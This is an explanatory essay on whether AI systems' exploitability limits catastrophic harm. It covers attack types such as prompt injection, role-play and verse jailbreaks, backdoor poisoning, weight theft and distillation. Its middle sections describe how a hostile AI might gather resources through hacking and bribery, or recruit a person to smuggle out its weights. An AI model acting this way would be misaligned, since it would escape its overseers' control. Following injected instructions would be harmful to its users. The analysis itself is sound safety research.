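# Whether criminals' ability to exploit AI systems would limit the catastrophic harm those systems could cause

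## What it means for an AI system to be exploitable, and what counts as a catastrophe

An artificial intelligence (AI) system's exploitability is how easily someone other than its owner can use it for their own purposes or take something from it. Security researchers treat this as a practical problem because people now let AI systems read their email, write software and spend money. Some people argue that systems that criminals can trick, hijack or rob would never gain, or never keep, enough power to cause a catastrophe. Critics reply that the most capable systems may be hard to exploit, that a hijacked system is itself dangerous, and that AI systems may exploit people more than people exploit them.

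The owner here is whoever has the right to decide what the system does. That right is often split. For example, a shop that runs its customer service on a rented model decides which tasks the system performs, while the company that built the model limits what anyone may do with it. An attacker may work against either.

### Models and agents

A current AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) explains that the model takes in text, passes it through the layers, each of which transforms the previous layer's output, and then produces text. Developers train the model by repeatedly adjusting the weights until the outputs are close to what they want. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Some developers publish their weights, and their models are called "open-weight".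 The companies with the most capable models keep the weights secret and sell access over the internet.

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions with tools, such as running code, sending messages or spending money. In Rescorla's example, a user asks an agent to book a meeting with Alice and Bob. Ordinary software around the model, called the wrapper, passes the model the request and a list of available tools. The model outputs the name of a tool that looks up free hours, and the wrapper runs it and returns the result. The model then outputs the name of a second tool, which sends the invitation. The loop continues until the model produces a closing message for the user, who may not have seen any of the steps.

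The model itself only produces text, and the software around it turns some of that text into actions. A wrong output can become a wrong payment before anybody reads it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that agents' failures can do more harm than chatbots' because a person may have no chance to step in. An agent is also of little use without access to some of its owner's passwords, card numbers or files, and it often has to read material that strangers wrote while it has that access.

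### The kinds of exploitation

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalogue of attacks on AI (NIST, 2025) covers only those that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning. Criminals can also use ordinary hacking, which the catalogue leaves out.

In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material an AI system reads, and the system follows them as if its owner had given them. This works because the model receives the owner's request and the stranger's text as one input and may fail to tell them apart. Suppose a woman asks her assistant to summarise the morning's email. One message contains an instruction in white type to forward her bank statements to an outside address, and the assistant forwards them. NIST also describes a self-spreading version, in which the hidden text includes an instruction to send the same text to everyone in the address book.

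A user jailbreaks a model by giving it an input that gets it to do what its developer trained it to refuse. For example, when a chatbot declines to write a scam email, the user might ask for a novel in which a persuasive ticket seller writes one. Rescorla reports that this sort of role-play works, and that researchers jailbroke a variety of models just by writing the forbidden request in verse.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a model misreads it, such as a stop sign with a few marks on it that a driverless car mistakes for a speed limit sign. The term comes from image recognition, but the idea applies to other AI systems too. Adversarial robustness is how well a system keeps working as intended when someone chooses its inputs to make it fail.

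An attacker can also poison a model's training data by planting material where the developer will collect it. For example, a hotel owner might fill review sites with fake praise, and a travel assistant trained on those sites would then recommend the hotel. In a subtler form, which NIST calls backdoor poisoning, the model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a small square of white pixels in a picture. This backdoor can survive later safety training.

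The remaining kinds owe little or nothing to the peculiarities of machine learning:

- Stolen credentials: a thief gets the password to a bookkeeper's account and gives orders to the bookkeeping agent, which obeys them as it should obey anyone who logs in with that password.
- Stolen weights: an employee leaves the company with a copy of the model on a disk and runs it at home.
- Ordinary software flaws: a firm neglects to update a server, and an intruder gets into the machine on which the agent runs.
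- Plain deception: a swindler sends a well-forged invoice, and the agent pays it, as a human clerk might have done.

Plain deception is easy to confuse with prompt injection. A forged invoice contains no command. An agent that pays it is still trying to follow its owner's instruction to pay genuine bills, but it mistakes the forgery for one. Training models to ignore every instruction from strangers would therefore end prompt injection but would not stop them from paying forged invoices.

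Distillation is similar to stealing a model's weights. Someone sends the model many questions and trains a second model on the answers, which produces an imitation without access to the original's weights. According to Rescorla, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, counted more than three million exchanges in one such campaign and blamed it on the Chinese developer Moonshot AI.

How the owner can respond depends on the kind of weakness. A firm can change a stolen password or update a neglected server. Flaws in the model itself are harder to fix. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers often cannot patch them as they patch ordinary software, and that some attacks require little or no access to the victim's network. Designers therefore tend to assume that an attack will sometimes succeed and restrict what the agent can do when it does, a practice both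 NIST and Rescorla describe. Exploitability thus depends on the whole system, including the software around the model. The same model is a greater liability to its owner if that software can move money than if it can only read a calendar.

### Hijacking, draining and buying

Hijacking is exploitation that redirects what a system does. Draining is exploitation that takes a system's money, data or computing power without redirecting its aims. The distinction depends on whose goals the system is serving when the loss occurs, not on what is taken. The email assistant that forwards bank statements to a stranger has been hijacked, even though the stranger gets only data. If the stranger had instead used a flaw in the server to copy the same statements from a folder, that would have been draining. The forged invoice is also a case of draining, because the agent that pays it is still trying to do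 its owner's accounts. An attacker can also stop a system from working, which is neither hijacking nor draining.

People were hijacking computers before AI agents existed. A botnet is a collection of compromised computers that someone other than their owners controls and can use all at once.

Exploiting an AI system is different from buying or renting one and using it as a tool. If a fraudster pays for a chatbot subscription and has it write polite letters to pensioners, the system is doing what a paying customer asked, and the fraudster hasn't exploited it. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) drew this distinction in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. They expected AI to make existing attacks cheaper by doing work that used to take human labour and skill, and they also expected new attacks on weaknesses in the AI systems that defenders use. Only the second kind of attack depends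 on exploitability, so there could still be plenty of AI-assisted crime even if nobody could trick or rob an AI system.

Jailbreaks are a borderline case of exploitation. The customer is allowed to use the service but not to get the particular answer, so a jailbreak is an exploit against the developer only. With open-weight models, even the developer is not being exploited. A user who downloads the weights can leave out the developer's filters and, as Rescorla notes, can retrain the model at modest cost until it no longer refuses. That user in practice owns the copy, and the developer cannot recall it.

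### Exploitability is not incompetence

An assistant can be competent even if a line of white text can fool it. Competence is about how a system performs on the inputs it meets in its ordinary work, while exploitability is about how it performs on inputs that somebody picked because they make it fail. NIST describes this as the difference between average-case and worst-case performance, and reports a tension between the two. Systems that developers optimise for accuracy alone tend to do poorly on adversarial robustness, while systems optimised for robustness may lose accuracy.

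An assistant that mishandles one message in ten thousand would be excellent at clerical work. But an attacker who learns what that message looks like can send it repeatedly, and the assistant will fail almost every time. The attack also depends on the assistant's skill, since an assistant that couldn't carry out instructions in plain language couldn't carry out hidden ones either.

Incompetence without exploitation is just as common. Rescorla mentions an agent that started deleting all of a Meta employee's messages with no attacker involved. Specialists often call such a case a "safety" problem and an attack a "security" problem. Rescorla warns that the distinction is blurry and attributes both to the fact that nobody can reliably predict how a model will behave on an input that is new to it. A system can also be bad at its job and nearly impossible to exploit, if no outsider can reach its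 inputs and it has nothing worth taking.

### Criminals, states and people who want destruction

Here, criminals are people who break the law mainly for profit. Governments also break into computers, usually for intelligence, military advantage or influence. A few attackers, such as a sect that hopes for mass death, want destruction for its own sake. Each group would value the same hijacked AI agent differently. Writers on AI risk sometimes distinguish the first two groups too. For example, one classification surveyed in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) has separate entries for weaponisation by criminals and by states.

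North Korea's hackers are a hard case for any such line. At the end of October 2026, thieves took more than $6.3 billion from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange by trading volume. The FBI and the US Secret Service blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that over several days the group ran thousands of seemingly automated transactions to hide where the money came from and to exchange it for coins that it could turn into ordinary currency. Any gang of thieves would do the same, but this group's proceeds go to a government. *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* (Radcliffe, 2026) reports that US agencies have repeatedly warned that stolen digital assets have become a major source of money for North Korea's weapons and military programmes.

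These hackers use criminal methods but work for a state and serve its purposes. The theft is good evidence of how much profit-seeking attackers can take from a well-funded company, and of their need for working markets in which to cash out. It is poor evidence of what ordinary criminals would do with a dangerous system, because an ordinary gang has no army to equip and has to worry about the police in its own country. TraderTraitor therefore belongs with the states, but a theory about criminals that excludes such groups will miss some of the most capable thieves.

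### What counts as a catastrophe

A catastrophe here means harm on the scale of mass death, lasting collapse of essential services, or permanent loss of human control. This threshold is much higher than the one in law. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), which regulates developers of the largest models, sets the threshold for "catastrophic risk" at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage or lost property, from a single incident. The model must also have contributed in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or by evading the control of its developer or user.

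A lawmaker who wants early reports has reason to set a low threshold. The Binance theft exceeded the law's money threshold six times over, though whether the law would cover it depends on what part, if any, a large AI model played. A loss on that scale still falls far short of a catastrophe in the stronger sense. The gap between the two thresholds matters for the argument about exploitability because after a harm that falls within it, such as a billion-dollar fraud or a week without power in one city, people can still find out what went wrong and repair it.

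A misaligned AI, deliberate misuse or an accident could each cause harm that meets the higher bar. These correspond to three of the four risk areas in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). The paper focuses on artificial general intelligence (AGI) systems that match the top one per cent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. The fourth area, structural risks, covers harms that arise from interactions among many people, companies and systems, where no single one is at fault.

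A misaligned AI is one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. It becomes a hostile AI once it is outside its owner's control and acts against people. Misalignment alone does not make an AI hostile. Bengio and colleagues list three conditions for a loss of control: the system must be able to undermine human control, it must tend to use that ability, and people must have deployed it where it has the opportunity to do so.

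In deliberate misuse, the bad intention comes from a person. Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI system that helps a hacker attack critical infrastructure. The system may work perfectly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that a system may accurately follow harmful human purposes.

In an accident, neither a person nor the AI system intends harm. For example, an agent running a power grid might overload a transmission line and cause an outage because it has no information that the line needs maintenance. Shah and colleagues think severe harm is much less likely to come from accidents than from the other two routes. Their reason is that ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual introduction, works well when there is no adversary.

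Real cases will mix the routes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which fit no single category, and mentions sequences in which misuse makes misalignment possible. Shah and colleagues describe a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to smuggle out its weights, which would be both a theft from the owner and an escape by the system.

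The same flaw can matter differently on each route because the routes differ in who means harm. Suppose an agent that schedules repairs for a regional power company reads email from contractors and is open to prompt injection. If the agent turned hostile, engineers might use the flaw to make it stand down, but a gang might use it to redirect the agent. A saboteur could use the flaw to take control of the agent instead of building or buying a system of his own. On the accident route, a dishonest contractor who only wants to be paid for an inspection he never made hides an instruction in an email telling the agent to mark the work as done, and some weeks later the power line fails. The tests that persuaded the company to trust the agent would not have revealed this danger if none of them included dishonest emails.

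Stealing a model's weights affects each kind of catastrophe differently. If the AI is hostile, its owner can't shut down a copy running on someone else's computer. Someone who wants to misuse the model can train it to stop refusing requests. Theft matters less for accidents because the model makes the same errors as before, though the developer can no longer watch for them or correct them.

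## The argument that exploitability limits harm, premise by premise

To cause a catastrophe, an AI system must gain some kind of power, such as control of important machinery, money, computing power, or people who do what it asks. It must also keep that power while others try to take it. The argument is that an exploitable system will struggle to do either, because criminals look for weaknesses wherever there is money to be made, without needing public spirit, coordination, or outside funding. The strongest form of the argument is only that exploitability makes a catastrophe less likely than it would be if the same systems were secure.

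Exploitability could limit harm through four mechanisms, each with its own premises. No published work appears to set out all four, so the premises below are a reconstruction, and each writer mentioned holds only the part attributed to them.

### People give exploitable systems less power

1. An AI system can cause a catastrophe only if it controls something important, and people decide whether it does.
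2. Advanced AI systems will remain easy to exploit.
3. The people who decide will find this out, because criminals will attack the systems and the owners will bear the losses.
4. They will then withhold power from the systems instead of accepting the losses.

The first premise has the most published support. Understanding AI's *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats*, from May 2023, compares a superintelligent AI to the physicist Leo Szilard, who realised in 1939 that a fission bomb was possible. But tens of thousands of other people had to build it, and President Truman decided how to use it. The article concludes that a hostile AI would struggle to do much damage as long as people keep control of physical assets.

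The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* gives the fullest statement of the rest of the argument. It predicts that poorly controlled AI will be "too error prone to make business sense", and that a system will have to prove itself in minor roles before anyone lets it make consequential decisions. In its example, if a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owner would shut it down and have it redesigned. The essay excludes military AI from its analysis. It also concedes that a careless company could be so large that its eventual bankruptcy would be little consolation.

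That essay is about errors, not crime. The difference matters for the third premise because a system could pass every minor test and still be easy to exploit. The argument from exploitability therefore works only if criminals find the flaws that ordinary use does not reveal.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Securing Intelligence* (2025) comes closer to the argument about crime. Because a hijacked agent is hard to distinguish from one working normally, it predicts that firms will confine agents to sandboxes, closed environments where they can do little damage, until someone solves the problem. The law could have a similar effect. The European Union's AI Act requires AI systems in high-risk roles to be resilient against adversarial attack. An article from the University of Edinburgh calls this an impossibly high bar if "resilient" is read literally. A regulator who read it that way would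 keep current systems out of those roles.

If this mechanism works, a hostile AI would have less machinery to use, accidents would do less damage, and hijackers would have fewer powerful systems to target. It would not stop someone who builds or buys a system to do harm, since that person wants it to have power. The protection may also be temporary, since the Council's article and Nguyen, in *Scaling Intelligence*, both treat insecurity as an obstacle to remove so that AI can spread.

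### Criminals drain a hostile AI

1. A hostile AI has to gather money, computing power and accounts over a long period before it can cause a catastrophe.
2. What it gathers is worth stealing, and it cannot go to the police.
3. It is still exploitable, so thieves can reach what it holds.
4. They take it faster than the AI can replace it.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, distinguishes two ways superhuman AI might take control of the future: destroying humanity rapidly, or gradually accumulating power and resources. Thieves could interfere only with the gradual route, and this argument covers only part of it. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* gives some support to the first premise. It predicts that a hostile AI would begin by acquiring resources and protecting itself, most likely through hacking, bribery and impersonation.

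Nobody seems to have argued outright that criminals would rob a hostile AI. *It looks like you're trying to take over the narrative* comes closest. It replies to a short story in which an AI called Clippy escapes, steals cryptocurrency and buys huge amounts of computing power, and it argues that rivals would already have exploited the same weaknesses. Anyone who starts a botnet today has to compete with a thousand others for the same insecure machines, and there should be similar competition to exploit badly written cryptocurrencies. Sellers of computing power also ask large customers for documents and in-person meetings.

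In this crowding-out argument, criminals keep the AI from getting resources rather than taking what it already has. One reader of the post objected that an industry finds software flaws and sells them to governments, which leave them unpatched, so a newcomer could still find flaws to use. Another suggested that the AI could hire people to attend the meetings.

A system could be very capable and still lose money to a trick. Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, gives an example in which a system picks one of two envelopes, knowing that each contains at least $8 and that one contains twice as much as the other. With no advance assumption about which sums are likely, the system may reason that if its envelope contains X dollars, the other is equally likely to contain 2X or X/2. The other envelope would then be worth ½(2X) + ½(X/2) = 1.25X on average.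 Since X is at least 8, switching seems to gain at least $2, so the system pays $1 to switch. By the same reasoning, it then pays another dollar to switch back, and a swindler can repeat this indefinitely.

Casper is interested in how people might contain a dangerous system, but his doubts also apply to theft. The trick works only if the system follows the rules of the game, and a powerful one might take both envelopes. The trick may also be unnecessary, because people could get a system to give up resources by offering it something it values more.

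### Outsiders use its flaws to stop it

1. A system that has become hostile still has exploitable flaws.
2. Someone outside finds one in time and can get the right input to the system.
3. The flaw lets that person shut the system down or make it stand down, and not merely cheat it.
4. The system cannot repair the flaw, or escape it by making a successor that lacks it.

Casper's paper also supports the first premise. He hypothesises that even a superintelligent system could have an Achilles heel, which he defines as a flaw that developers could introduce through design or training, that persists over time, causes failures only in unusual situations, and barely affects ordinary performance. He also gives a good reason to doubt the fourth premise. A system that recognises its own weakness may have reason to build a successor without it, and he concludes that most such flaws are not stable by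 default once a system can create other systems.

The outsiders here could be police, soldiers, engineers at a rival company or hobbyists. Criminals may well be the first to discover a flaw because they look hardest, but a gang that can make money from a hostile AI has a reason to keep it running. If nobody finds a flaw, there is no ready-made alternative. Vermeer, writing for the research organisation RAND, considers AI tools built to hunt down a rogue AI speculative and possibly dangerous in themselves.

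The argument applies mainly to hostile AI. Exploitability could also help against deliberate misuse, if defenders could jam a system that a malicious owner was using. It adds little protection against accidents, since the owner can usually switch the system off once someone notices the problem.

### Early crimes prompt repairs

1. Criminals attack AI systems while the systems still have little power, because small thefts pay too.
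2. The victims notice their losses and can trace them to the flaw.
3. Someone who is able to repair the flaw has a reason to do so.
4. The repairs also cover the flaws that could lead to a catastrophe.
5. They come faster than the systems gain power.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), by the research organisation FAR.AI, supports the third premise. It argues that once much of the world economy depends on vulnerable AI, work on adversarial robustness could attract as much money as all information security does today, or even as much as a country's defence budget. But it puts only a 20% chance on solving adversarial robustness before "transformative" AI arrives, with 45% on solving it afterwards and 35% on never solving it. Its standard for "solved" is also low, since it would allow attackers to permanently trick AI systems into giving them 10% more in a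 trade, provided nobody could exploit the systems to cause a catastrophe.

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety* (2024), give a formal argument about early failure, which they illustrate with a climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but could not prevent the fall. It would be better to refuse and let her break a few bones now. The same reasoning implies that AI safety measures make the expected outcome worse, assuming that a safety failure is certain, that failures get worse as AI gets more powerful, and that safety measures delay the first failure. The paper does not discuss criminals, but according to the repair argument, they would cause an AI system to fail while it was still relatively weak.

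The climbing comparison is weaker than it first seems, because Cappelen and his colleagues define an AI failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. A stolen payroll would not count as a fall, so the climber would carry on. The repair argument depends on people learning from much smaller losses, but the philosophers consider a view on which a minor fall may teach the climber little, while a broken ankle forces her to change her approach. They doubt that learning would keep up in any case, because fallible people and organisations have to put the lessons into practice. The repair argument also depends on a series of survivable failures coming first, but Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) warn in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* that a single failure of a superintelligent system might leave no chance of recovery.

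The routes to harm that repairs guard against depend on what people repair. A more robust AI system is harder to hijack and less likely to cause an accident when someone feeds it false information, but it may still be misaligned. Better checks on payments, laboratories and power stations would help regardless of who or what is behind an attack. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* makes this point about stopping a superintelligence at the moment it tries to do harm, which would work whether the system is misaligned or faithfully serves a bad person.

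### A simple model

A formula can show how the arguments fit together:

risk = d × [m × (1 − s) + h]

Here d is the chance that people give an AI system dangerous power, and m is the chance that the system then causes a catastrophe unprompted, through hostility or by accident. Its flaws let outsiders stop it with probability s, and a hijacker uses it to cause a catastrophe with probability h. Adding the last two terms ignores cases in which both happen, which makes little difference when the probabilities are small.

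Withholding power lowers d. Draining and stopping both raise s, because a hostile AI that thieves have ruined can do no more harm than one that is switched off. The numbers in this table are invented only to show how the formula works.

| System | d | m | s | h | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0.016 |
| Exploitable, low hijacking risk | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
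| Exploitable, high hijacking risk | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.022 |

In the second row, the term in brackets is 0.02 × 0.7 + 0.002 = 0.016, and half of that is 0.008. Exploitability has halved the risk. In the third row only h changes, and this makes the exploitable system more dangerous than the secure one.

The two systems are equally dangerous when 0.5 × (0.014 + h) = 0.016, which gives h = 0.018. This break-even value depends heavily on the claim that people withhold power from the exploitable system. If they give it power as readily as they give it to the secure one, d stays at 0.8 and the break-even value of h falls to 0.006.

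It also depends on m. If m were 0.002 instead of 0.02, the first break-even value would be 0.0018, also a tenth of what it was. The less dangerous AI systems are when left to themselves, the less harm exploitability can prevent, so a smaller hijacking risk is enough to outweigh the benefit. *AI as Normal Technology* describes catastrophic misalignment as by far the most speculative risk it discusses. Someone who agrees should probably choose a low m, which gives them less reason to welcome exploitability.

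The model leaves out people who misuse their own systems. It also gives m the same value in every row, which may understate the risk from exploitable systems. FAR.AI mainly worries that a system in training will exploit the helper models that developers use to judge it, and become misaligned as a result. However, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* does not predict that attackers exploiting an AI system would directly cause catastrophic harm, which suggests a low h. That judgement dates from 2023, when few AI systems could spend money or run other software unsupervised.

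The repair argument is about how these values change over time. Suppose d starts at 0.05, s at 0.3 and h at 0.03. The risk is then 0.0022, which leaves room for mistakes. If d rises to 0.5 before anyone repairs the flaws, the risk reaches 0.022. If repairs cut h to 0.002 before d rises, the risk reaches only 0.011, even if they also reduce s to 0 by closing every flaw that outsiders could have used to stop the system.

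But repairs also reassure people. If the repaired system seems safe enough that d rises to 0.8, the risk is 0.0176, more than twice the figure in the table's second row. The benefits of the four mechanisms therefore can't simply be added together. Successful repairs remove the reason for withholding power, and they may also remove the means of stopping a hostile system.

### Flaws that restrain and flaws that arm

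The table treats s and h as independent, but often the same flaw determines both. The argument needs flaws that are serious enough to let people stop a system but too minor to let them use it as a weapon. If d stays the same, exploitability reduces the risk only when h is smaller than m × s, which is 0.006 with the numbers above. This condition is hard to meet because being able to stop the system helps only in the two cases in a hundred in which it would otherwise have caused a catastrophe, whereas a hijacker can use the flaw in the other 98 as well.

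Casper describes a theoretical flaw that people could use either to stop an agent or to make it cause harm. An agent has this flaw if it always takes an action once it has a proof that it will take it. By Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove "if X is provable, then X is true" can also prove X. The agent can prove that if "I will switch myself off" is provable, it will switch itself off. A proof that it will switch itself off therefore exists, and anyone who shows the agent that proof can make it do so. The same reasoning works for any other action, such as opening the gates of a dam.

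Today's AI agents do not choose their actions by formal proof, but prompt injection can also either reduce or increase the harm they cause, as with the power company's scheduling agent.

Some flaws let an attacker hinder a system but not make it cause serious harm. FAR.AI's post describes a hypothetical self-driving car whose training rewards it with 1 point for reaching its destination, 3 points for circling the block whenever it sees certain stickers on road signs, and −10 points for crashing. An attacker could use the stickers to waste the passengers' time but not to make the car crash. Criminals looking for profit would have little use for such flaws and no particular reason to look for them. Developers could deliberately build in a similar weakness, such as a switch that the system will not resist, but the protection would then come from the design and not from criminals.

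Draining a hostile AI's resources avoids part of the difficulty, because a thief who empties its bank account gets money, not control of the system. But a thief who steals computing power can use it to run another AI, and one who steals the weights has a copy of the hostile AI.

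## Whether insecurity keeps a technology from being given power

The claim that people will give exploitable AI systems less power is a prediction about how owners behave once they know a technology is insecure. People have already had to decide whether to keep using older technologies that were insecure. Most kept using email and payment cards despite decades of crime. But the US Defense Department gave up on internet voting, the Netherlands went back to paper ballots, and the software industry dropped Adobe Flash.

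### Email and payment cards

Email is open to abuse because anyone can write to anyone else at almost no cost. Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, measured how spammers make money from this. They infiltrated Storm, a botnet that sent spam from hijacked computers. Storm's operators sent orders to these computers through other hijacked machines, called proxies. The researchers ran eight proxies and changed the links in some of the spam that passed through, so that anyone who clicked reached a harmless copy of the advertised website. They could then count the visitors without taking anyone's money.

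Researchers tracked more than 469 million emails in three spam campaigns. Only 28 visitors reached the fake pharmacy's purchase page. In *Spamalytics*, a blog post about the study, Dries Buytaert gives the rate as one sale per 12.5 million emails.

A spam campaign makes money if the chance that a message leads to a sale, multiplied by the profit on a sale, exceeds the cost of sending the message. Kanich and colleagues cite an estimate that spam cost less than $80 per million messages to send, while a million advertisements by post cost at least $250,000. At $80 per million, the 12.5 million emails needed to get one order of pills would cost $1,000, which is a lot for one order. Spam makes more sense for people who control the hijacked machines themselves, since the machines' owners pay for the computers and the electricity.

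Spam costs everyone else far more than it earns spammers. *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimates that it cost American companies and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. That is roughly $100 of harm for each dollar of revenue. Kanich and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 120 billion spam messages a day.

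People kept using email despite spam. They paid for filters, and the spammers adapted. When email providers began to block the addresses of known spammers, the spammers moved to botnets, whose machines had clean records. When filters began to recognise repeated text, the spammers varied each message slightly. The filters still helped enough to matter. Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012) quotes Rao and Reiley's view that email would probably not be popular without filters. So insecurity might well have limited email if nobody had found a tolerable defence. Because filters provided one, people went on to use email for contracts, medical results and resetting the passwords to their other accounts.

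Payment cards have a similar history, and it is better documented. According to the Nilson Report's *Global Card Fraud Losses at $33 Billion* (2026), fraud cost banks, merchants and payment processors $33.41 billion in 2024. Card payments and withdrawals came to $51.92 trillion that year, so the loss was 6.43 cents per $100, down from 6.58 cents the year before. The report projects that annual losses will reach $48.5 billion by 2034, but that card use will grow faster, bringing the rate down to about 5.7 cents. The industry can therefore reasonably regard the falling rate as progress even as its total losses rise.

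The fraud rate also varies a good deal between countries without much visible effect on card use. Americans kept using cards even though the United States accounted for 42% of fraud losses in 2024 and only 26% of card volume, or about 10 cents lost per $100 compared with about 5 cents elsewhere.

The industry's main fix was the chip, which produces a new code for each transaction, so a copied card is nearly useless in a shop. Criminals moved to places where the chip did not help. A speaker at a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives said that after Britain introduced chips, fraud with counterfeit cards in shops fell by 56% but online fraud rose by 64%.

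The United States adopted chip cards late, and card companies sped up the change by making shops liable for some fraud. From October 2015, if someone paid with a counterfeit copy of a chip card at a shop that had not installed a chip reader, the shop bore the loss instead of the bank that issued the card. Fumiko Hayashi of the Kansas City Fed, part of the US central bank, found that chips were used in less than 5% of in-person debit and credit card payments in 2015 and nearly 90% in 2022.

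The effect on fraud was mixed. Hayashi compared two kinds of debit card network. On those that grew out of cash machines, where customers usually enter a PIN, counterfeit fraud fell from 3.2 cents per $100 in 2015 to 1.7 cents in 2021. On networks such as Visa and Mastercard, it barely changed over the same period, going from 9.0 to 9.1 cents, while fraud with lost or stolen cards nearly tripled to 4.5 cents. Lost and stolen card fraud probably rose because these networks asked for a signature instead of a PIN and then, in 2018, stopped asking even for that. Total in-person fraud on these networks reached 14.9 cents per $100 in 2021, compared with slightly more than 1 cent for cards in France. Many American companies chose the more convenient method even though they knew of a safer one that other countries already used.

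### Why people put up with insecurity

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the security engineer Ross Anderson argued that bad incentives cause insecurity at least as much as bad technology does. His first example was cash machine fraud. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove that the bank was wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries grew careless and suffered more fraud than American banks, even though they spent more on security. In a later interview, *The Threat*, Anderson said more generally that things go wrong when one person guards a system and another suffers when it fails.

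Sometimes the victims have no connection with the system. Anderson notes that someone might spend $100 on software to protect their own computer, but probably wouldn't spend even $1 to stop criminals from using it to attack Amazon. Storm depended on computers whose owners had little incentive to prevent such attacks.

Buyers also have trouble telling secure products from insecure ones. Anderson borrows an example from the economist George Akerlof, in which a used-car market contains 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which is which. A buyer who thinks the odds are even will offer $2,000. Nobody will sell a good car for that, so only bad cars are for sale, and once buyers notice, the price drops to $1,000. Similarly, a company that spends money securing its software can't charge more for it if customers can't check that it's secure.

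Independent testing could help, but Anderson found that it often didn't. Under the international Common Criteria scheme, the seller chose and paid the laboratory that evaluated its product, so it had a reason to look for the most lenient one. An earlier American scheme avoided this problem because the government, which was going to rely on the products, tested them itself.

Companies also have reason to release an insecure product early and repair it later. A product such as an operating system becomes more valuable as more people use it, and customers find it expensive to switch, so the first company to sell one may keep the market. Strict security can even drive away the outside programmers whose work makes the product useful, because it makes that work harder.

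Even a conscientious seller could not offer perfect security. Anderson imagines a program with a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find about one. A defender who tests for 10 million hours will find about 10,000, which gives a 1% chance of having found the attacker's bug. (Anderson says the defender finds 100,000 bugs and has a 10% chance, but his assumptions give the lower figures used here, which strengthen his point.) Buyers of complex software therefore have to choose among products that are all insecure to some degree, or do without.

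All this suggests that a company will use an insecure system when its gains exceed the losses it expects to bear itself. Suppose an AI agent saves a company $100,000 a year, and there is a 1% chance each year that someone hijacks it and causes $20 million of damage. If $2 million of this falls on the company and the rest on its customers and strangers, the company's expected loss is $20,000 a year. It will use the agent, although the total expected loss is $200,000 a year, twice the saving.

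Making the company liable for all of the damage would stop it from using the agent, as long as it could pay. But if the company owns only $5 million, it can't lose more than that, whatever a court orders, so its expected loss falls to $50,000 and it will still use the agent. These numbers are invented, but the problem gets worse as the possible harm grows, and no company could pay for a catastrophe.

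Card fraud is easier to manage than a rare disaster because it consists of a huge number of small losses. Banks can use past losses to predict next year's total fairly well, include it in their fees and refund the victims. They have no such record for a rare disaster. The history of payment cards shows that owners will tolerate frequent, modest crime, but not that they would knowingly accept a small chance of ruin. Judging by the arithmetic above, they might if most of the ruin fell on other people.

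### Voting machines, Flash and macros

Voting is the clearest case of insecurity keeping computers out of an important role. In the early 2000s, the US Defense Department built the Secure Electronic Registration and Voting Experiment (SERVE), which would have let soldiers and other Americans abroad vote over the internet from a Windows computer. It cost $22 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Web Voting Program Scrapped*. The department planned to collect up to 100,000 votes from seven states in 2004 and aimed eventually to serve about six million people.

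Four of the ten experts the department had asked to review SERVE recommended stopping the project. Their report, *A Security Analysis of the Secure Electronic Registration and Voting Experiment (SERVE)* (Jefferson, Rubin and colleagues, 2004), argued that one person or a hostile government could change votes on a large scale, and that some attacks might leave no trace. The four praised the engineers and said the weaknesses lay in the internet and in ordinary home computers, so no redesign of SERVE would remove them.

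They also warned against treating a 2004 vote that appeared to go well as evidence that the system was secure, because an undetected attack looks exactly like no attack. Most people would take it as strong evidence anyway, and officials would expand the system, making it a more valuable target. Deputy Defense Secretary Paul Wolfowitz cancelled the use of SERVE in that year's election because the department could not ensure that the votes were legitimate, according to an official news report, *Defense Department axing Internet voting plans* (Garamone, 2004). Overseas voters could still vote by paper ballot or fax.

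The Netherlands had adopted electronic voting much more widely before abandoning it. Jacobs and Pieters describe in *Electronic Voting in the Netherlands* how the government promoted voting machines from 1994 and local councils welcomed them as modern and efficient. Public debate was mostly about whether elderly people would find them easy to use. The official requirements covered power cuts and failed components in detail, but they barely addressed fraud and did not mention recounts.

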